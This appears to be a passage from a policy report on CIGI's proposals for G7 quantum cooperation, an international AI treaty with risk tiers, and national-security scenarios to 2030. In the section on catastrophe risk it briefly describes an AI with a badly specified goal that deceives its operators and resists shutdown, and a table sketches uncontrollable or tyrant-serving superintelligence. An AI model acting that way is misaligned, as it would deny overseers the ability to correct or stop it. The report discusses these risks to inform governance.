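The quantum working group is the closest match of the five, and its history is unusually well documented. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who co-wrote the brief, presented the contact group to officials and others in Waterloo on 2 April. The proposal then went into the communiqué and on to the Canadian presidency, and regulators in Canada and elsewhere in the G7 invited him to explain it, according to his employer, the University of Ottawa (2025).

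The leaders set up something rather different from the Think7 proposal. They asked the working group to inform cooperation on research and commercialisation, including joint calls for research projects, to discuss policy, and to assess the effects of quantum technology on society. These tasks do not include the most distinctive part of the proposal, mapping who depends on whom for parts. The leaders promised in another paragraph to secure quantum supply chains, but they did not give that job to the working group.

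Others had started pressing earlier for quantum technology to be on the agenda. Lisa Lambert, another of the brief's authors, heads the trade association Quantum Industry Canada. In October 2024, more than two months before the deadline for Think7 abstracts, the association and its counterparts abroad wrote to Canada's leaders asking them to make quantum technology a priority across the G7. The Quantum Insider's *Canada Makes Quantum Technology a G7 Priority* (2025) attributes the result to months of lobbying. If Lambert's arguments did persuade the government, they may have done so through the letter, and Think7 would have been the association's second route to the same officials.

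The government had been considering quantum technology even earlier. In May 2024 Canadian foreign ministry officials visited a Stanford University centre on the subject to prepare for the presidency. Mauritz Kop, the centre's founder, hosted them, and a post on his blog claims that the Kananaskis statement "directly reflects" what they discussed. The post, Innovation, Quantum-AI Technology & Law's *Mauritz Kop and Mark Lemley Host Canadian Quantum Governance Delegation* (2024), carries the date of the visit but describes the summit held a year later, so somebody revised it after the outcome was known. The ministers in Montréal instead credited Italy, saying that they were building on its efforts to bring quantum technologies to the G7 agenda in 2024.

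The G7 also had a diplomatic reason to take up quantum technology. President Trump had put tariffs on his G7 partners and talked of annexing Canada, and quantum computing was a politically neutral subject on which everyone could still agree. Rapson (2025), who had also co-written two of the Think7 briefs, made this point in *International Governance and Quantum Computing* the day before the summit. With so many people pushing for quantum technology, the G7 would probably have taken it up without Think7. The brief may have helped to suggest a standing group, but no government has said so in any document.

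### Adoption before regulation

Canada's priority on AI was to get more people using it. In their statement, the leaders argued that small and medium-sized companies are the backbone of G7 economies and that AI will make countries richer only if these companies adopt it. The leaders promised to help them get the skills, computing power and working examples they need to move from being "AI-aware to being AI-powered". In Montréal, Canada launched a blueprint of successful uses and the ministers published a toolkit for small companies, as The Quantum Insider's *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks* (2025) reports.

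Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in the week before the summit that Canada would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation alone. This is a reasonable position for a mid-sized economy next to the United States, since strict rules in one country might drive companies away without making the technology much safer. It is also an argument for acting through the G7, and da Mota and colleagues used it that way.

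The government thought trust would help AI spread, and tried to build it by giving guidance to the companies that use AI. The CIGI researchers wanted more from the companies that develop it. For example, an accounting firm with ten employees might want a chatbot to handle clients' tax questions. A toolkit can tell the firm what to ask the supplier about testing and security, but the firm can't check the answers. A mandatory report that somebody had reviewed would help it more.

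John Kirton of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group admires what Canada did. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counts 47 commitments in the leaders' AI statement and 21 in their quantum technology statement, the first any G7 summit had made on quantum. Together with two more in the chair's summary, these made up almost half of the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis. By his count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments dealt with risks when Canada last hosted, at Charlevoix in 2018, but only eight did in 2025. Kirton wrote the paper for a round table that Amazon Web Services, which sells AI computing, helped to organise.

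Kirton adds that G7 members have kept their priority promises on AI 92 per cent of the time since 2018, but this average is based on only four assessed commitments. The G7 Research Group (2026) put average compliance with the Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum and digital matters at 91 per cent a year after the summit. These scores measure whether governments did what they promised, and a promise to raise awareness of a voluntary framework is not hard to keep.

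### Quantum technology at Évian

CIGI kept working on quantum policy after its year as convenor. Forrest wrote a brief on the subject with Kop, who is now a CIGI senior fellow as well, and Kop returned to it before the leaders met at Évian, France, in June 2026. Kop (2026), in *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*, thought Kananaskis an important step but called its machinery "light", because the leaders had set no timelines or benchmarks and no way of holding members to their word. He asked them to take five decisions:

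1. Agree on shared milestones for moving critical infrastructure to quantum-safe encryption, and report progress every year.
2. Assess the weak points in quantum supply chains together and find trusted alternative suppliers.
3. Take a common position in the bodies that set technical standards.
4. Coordinate export controls.
5. Deal with the concentration of quantum computing power, patents and talent in a few companies and countries.

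Kop wanted the working group to turn these into finished products, each with a deadline and a responsible institution, and to report to the leaders' summit in 2027. He answered the objection that the G7 moves too slowly by noting that it had coordinated sanctions within months and launched the Hiroshima process in less than a year. The sanctions are a doubtful comparison because they were a response to an emergency.

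The first two items on his list are close to what Think7 had asked for in 2025. That a CIGI fellow was asking again suggests the working group had not been doing this work. Meanwhile, Canada kept making the kind of bilateral agreement that the task force had found hard to compare. It announced new agreements on quantum technology with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Germany around the time of the Montréal meeting, and signed another with France in May 2026, according to the Government of Canada (2026).

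The digital ministers who met in Paris that month welcomed the continuation of the working group and thanked the think tanks and other engagement groups for their contributions. At Évian, the leaders mentioned quantum technology in only one sentence of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They intended to keep preparing the financial system for it and remained committed to securing quantum supply chains. For the financial part, they relied on a report by a separate group of G7 central banks, which the Bank of Canada and the Banque de France set up after Kananaskis and co-chair. They adopted none of Kop's deadlines and did not mention the working group he had hoped to strengthen.

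## Seeking an international agreement on advanced AI

CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative proposes a treaty under which countries would license powerful AI systems, build the riskier ones only in a shared laboratory, and forbid some until there is a way to make them safe. This is much harder for governments to agree to than supporting quantum technology, which was politically neutral enough for every G7 government to back.

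Duncan Cass-Beggs directs the initiative. He worked in the Canadian public service and then led strategic foresight at the OECD from 2016 to 2022, according to the OECD's *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. Strategic foresight means preparing for several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast.

He was already working on extreme AI risks before he came to CIGI. In October 2022 his OECD unit helped convene a closed workshop whose guests included a co-founder of Anthropic and staff from OpenAI and DeepMind. Participants agreed that AI could come to pose critical and perhaps existential risks and that governments should pay attention, according to the OECD's published summary (2023). CIGI therefore can't take credit for the OECD's interest in the subject.

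### One treaty for three problems

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a treaty in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. They start from three problems they think no government can solve alone.

One question is how to share the benefits of AI. Many people could miss out for lack of basic infrastructure, since only 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe. Companies also have little reason to use AI for things that help everyone but earn little, such as some vaccines. Most of the profits could go to the few who own the best systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away any profits above a threshold such as one per cent of world output. They want such promises early, because people are more willing to give up money they don't yet have.

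Another problem is the risk of catastrophe. Terrorists or hostile states could use AI to design a pathogen or attack power grids. People could also lose control of the AI. A system with a badly specified goal might deceive its operators and resist shutdown, because it might pursue that goal more successfully if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off.

The remaining problem is that a small number of people in a few rich countries now choose which AI systems to build, although the risks fall on everyone.

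Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose a framework convention, a treaty that, like the UN climate convention, sets general aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Countries would agree on an objective and principles, and would meet regularly as a conference of the parties. They could then negotiate protocols one at a time, on subjects ranging from access to AI to its military use. Governments deadlocked over sharing profits could still agree on how to stop engineered pandemics. But a country could also sign the general part, take credit for it and never join a protocol that would bind it.

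Earlier that year, Villalobos and Maas (2024) had also considered a framework convention on AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, in which they thanked Cass-Beggs for his comments. They preferred a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations on matters where states already converge. CIGI's plan addresses a framework convention's lack of specific obligations by making one protocol an early priority.

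### What the safety protocol would require

That protocol would cover AI that could cause a global catastrophe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues put it first because the harm could be enormous and could come within a few years. They also think governments will find it easier to agree on avoiding mass death than on most other things. Members would have to keep unacceptably dangerous systems out of any territory they control, enforce common standards and cooperate with monitoring of their AI facilities. How strictly they treated a system would depend on its risk to the world:

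1. **Negligible risk.** There are no common restrictions, and countries regulate as they like.
2. **Manageable risk.** Developers and users need a licence. National authorities can issue it, but they apply global standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model.
3. **Tolerable risk.** Only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system, so that companies and countries don't cut corners to beat each other.
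4. **Unacceptable risk.** Nobody may build the system until adequate safety and control methods exist.

Five bodies would run this, and governments could adapt existing organisations for the purpose. A council would take the political decisions, such as where to set the limits. A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of system. An agency would write standards and check compliance, the laboratory would do the joint research, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

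The design separates the political question of how much risk people will accept from the scientific question of how much risk a system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core typically has to be below one in 10,000 a year.

Suppose the council allowed licensed companies to build only systems with less than a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and scientists' estimates for a company's proposed model ran from one in a million to one in a thousand. Under the precautionary approach in the paper, regulators would use the worst estimate, so the company could not build the model. It would then have a good reason to pay for better research into the risk, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues intend, but just as good a reason to lobby the council for a looser limit. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also acknowledge that methods for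 estimating the risk of a new AI system are in their infancy, whereas nuclear engineers can draw on decades of experience with reactors.

The plan is vaguest about how talks would begin, and it does not name a government that might call the first meeting. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest refining the design with governments and other groups, testing it against difficult scenarios, and encouraging the AI safety summits and UN consultations to adopt it. A core group of countries could join the protocol first, though it should eventually apply everywhere.

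### Speed, rivalry and verification

Treaties are slow, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues think dangerous systems could arrive soon. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, began negotiating the first binding treaty on AI in spring 2022 and took about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). That is quick for a treaty, but it lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies, which postpones the hardest question. The climate convention is a more discouraging precedent, because countries signed it in 1992 and its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005.

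Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that governments should agree on the core measures before they fully understand the risks, and improve those measures later. This explains why governments ought to hurry, but it doesn't give much reason to think they will. Their better reply is that a design made in advance could save governments from improvising badly in a crisis. Medhora made a similar case for CIGI's early work on the leaders' G20.

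Rivalry between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought the search for a single institution had already faded because the problems were too multifaceted and the actors too varied. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that geopolitical tension could make AI development more secretive and harder to control, but answer that both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from the 2023 summit, and that both seem to want to keep autonomous weapons under human oversight and out of nuclear systems. These are real agreements, but they required little sacrifice from either country, whereas the protocol could require the United States to stop its leading companies from building their next product. A core group could start without the two countries, but it would then mostly regulate countries that do not build the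 most powerful AI.

Verification is difficult even between countries that trust each other. Inspectors would need to know who was using large amounts of computing power anywhere in the world, and for what. In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledged that many of the necessary technologies were not ready, nor were reliable tests for dangerous capabilities. If computing gets cheaper or algorithms more efficient, more people will be able to build dangerous systems, and inspectors will have more places to watch. The paper sensibly recommends more research, but nobody could yet enforce the protocol in full.

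A rival design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. The agreement would also prohibit research that made cheating harder to detect, and would rely on several kinds of verification. Scher and colleagues believe it would work technically if countries adopted it now, though new ways of developing AI could weaken it. In the conference version, published in July 2026, they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

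This design handles rivalry better, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that matter. But it would be of little use if either country refused. CIGI's plan gives other countries something to join in the meantime and offers poorer ones a share of the benefits. The two plans are more alike on superintelligence than they appear, since CIGI's top tier is also a ban that lasts until somebody can show the technology is safe.

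### Membership, attendance and commentary

CIGI was counting on existing forums to take up its treaty, so its standing in them matters. It is closest to the OECD, where Cass-Beggs has a formal but advisory role as a member of the Expert Group on AI Futures. He used to run the OECD's foresight work, so he would have been an obvious choice even without CIGI.

CIGI has no known institutional role in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Canada and France initiated the partnership, which grew out of the G7, according to the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024). OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* dates its start to June 2020, with 15 members. Jeni Tennison, a CIGI senior fellow according to Tech Policy Press' *Jeni Tennison*, co-chaired GPAI's working group on data governance. But GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report*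 (2022) lists her under Connected by Data, a campaign she founded, so her role is a personal link to CIGI.

GPAI's history also suggests that founding five international bodies would be difficult. The partnership struggled to find a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), and in July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own AI work. Under the plan in the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), members of both organisations take part on an equal footing under the GPAI name. If governments that broadly agreed struggled to fund a modest partnership reliably, they would find it harder still to pay for an inspection agency and a laboratory.

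CIGI's only recorded involvement with the first two AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, is commentary. Cass-Beggs and colleagues welcomed the Bletchley Declaration and Seoul's plans for common risk thresholds and a network of national safety institutes as signs of resolve, but judged international efforts insufficient for AI that might change the world quickly.

During the Paris summit of February 2025, Cass-Beggs was due to speak at a university conference in the city, according to ENS's *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. A year later, the news agency ANI interviewed him on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit. He said countries could enjoy most of what AI offers while agreeing not to make superintelligence "until we can be sure that it can be controlled". The interview, published in The Tribune as *India has crucial role in pulling world together on AI* (2026), does not establish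 whether he had a formal role at the summit. CIGI is not known to have made a formal submission to any of the four summits.

Duncan Cass-Beggs took part in the 2025 Singapore conference on AI safety research. SCAI's *Duncan Cass-Beggs* (2025), a page from the conference, lists him as a contributor. This is better evidence of participation than an interview, although governments don't negotiate treaties at research conferences.

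CIGI researchers also commented on the Canadian government's plans. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, Cass-Beggs called for a new AI institute and a counterpart within government as soon as possible, partly to help Canada prepare for its 2025 G7 presidency. Canada did launch an AI safety institute, and da Mota and Cass-Beggs commented on it in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*. These articles show what CIGI wanted, but anyone could have written them without access to officials.

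### Five futures for the Privy Council Office

CIGI had much better access on 26 March 2025, when it held a full-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security with the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department. About 30 people came, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They could later use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

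The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many companies or countries are at the frontier. They chose five of the 30 resulting combinations. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 CIGI report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them.

| Scenario for 2030 | What it involves | Main response |
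|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is little better than in 2025 but easier to control. Economies still grow fast as people put it to use, and criminals misuse it. | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | AI transforms the economy without matching people at everything. Humans gradually lose their place in decisions. | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
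| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or countries control superintelligent systems, and may go to war. | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One company or government controls the only superintelligence and could become a global tyrant. | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control the superintelligence, which may destroy humanity. | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

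Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider some of the five scenarios more likely than others. They doubt that progress will stall, and they think it highly unrealistic that people could reliably control a superintelligence by 2030. They included scenarios with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policy makers are hoping for it.

The Hyperpower scenario leads to an unusual argument for sharing control of the most powerful AI. A faction that controlled both a superintelligence and an army could ignore courts and parliaments, so the usual checks might fail even in an established democracy. If rival military powers controlled the system together, each could threaten to retaliate against any partner that tried to seize it. Citizens of a democracy might therefore be safer if their own government did not control the system alone. The argument supports CIGI's idea of a joint laboratory,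 but the same rivalry could leave the laboratory unable to decide anything.

Their main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for the possibility that a company or state builds AI at or above human level within five years. They argue that even a five per cent chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. Other recommendations came up among the participants:

- Limit AI systems that could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, and strengthen defences against such attacks.
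- Negotiate arms control for AI, and limit its use in key military decisions.
- Build checks within companies, countries and international bodies so that no single faction can take control of the most powerful systems.
- Prevent anyone from developing AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks until a legitimate process finds the global risk tolerable.

If the United States and China won't cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the foundations of an agreement that both countries could join later. That is a more realistic role for Canada than brokering a universal treaty.

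They are less convincing on timing. They divide policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which guard against one, and suggest that governments may need to carry out both kinds as soon as possible. But a government would have trouble pursuing some of the bets at the same time, though it could prepare them all. For a stall they recommend removing regulatory obstacles so that AI spreads quickly, while for the Precarious Precipice they recommend international limits, if needed, on how much of society to automate.

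Officials heard the ideas at the workshop, which their department helped to organise, but this doesn't show that they agreed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that the report does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. Canada's next big statement on AI, the AI for All strategy, had different priorities. Prime Minister Mark Carney presented it in June 2026 as a way to bring growth and prosperity. In *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, which CIGI published, Marijan found that the strategy largely overlooked international and security questions. Security officials may have used the workshop in unpublished advice, but the strategy would have been a natural place for its influence to show.

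*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD paper, comes closer to the workshop's ideas. It describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, much like the range that CIGI had used in Ottawa 11 months earlier. The acknowledgements mention the Expert Group on AI Futures, to which Cass-Beggs belongs, but do not name him or CIGI. Hamish Hobbs attended the OECD's 2022 workshop and works in the unit that Cass-Beggs once led. People with so much shared background could easily have arrived at similar scenarios without borrowing them.

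### Calls for international action in 2026

Several governments and the United Nations moved a little closer to CIGI's position in 2026, but no known document credits CIGI. G7 leaders held a session on AI at the Évian summit in June, and in September a Canadian minister talked with G7 counterparts about an AI safety organisation. Such a body could become the core group that CIGI's protocol allows for, which would include the United States but not China. But the idea of an international body has other obvious sources. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

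In November, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States and China did not sign. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The workshop report recommends a measure similar to the alerts, better monitoring of AI incidents, as one of its "no regrets" measures. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and CIGI's protocol depends on such limits.

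Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This proposal is the year's closest to CIGI's convention in its worldwide scope and urgency. But Guterres had already backed the idea of an international agency in 2023, the year before CIGI published its paper.
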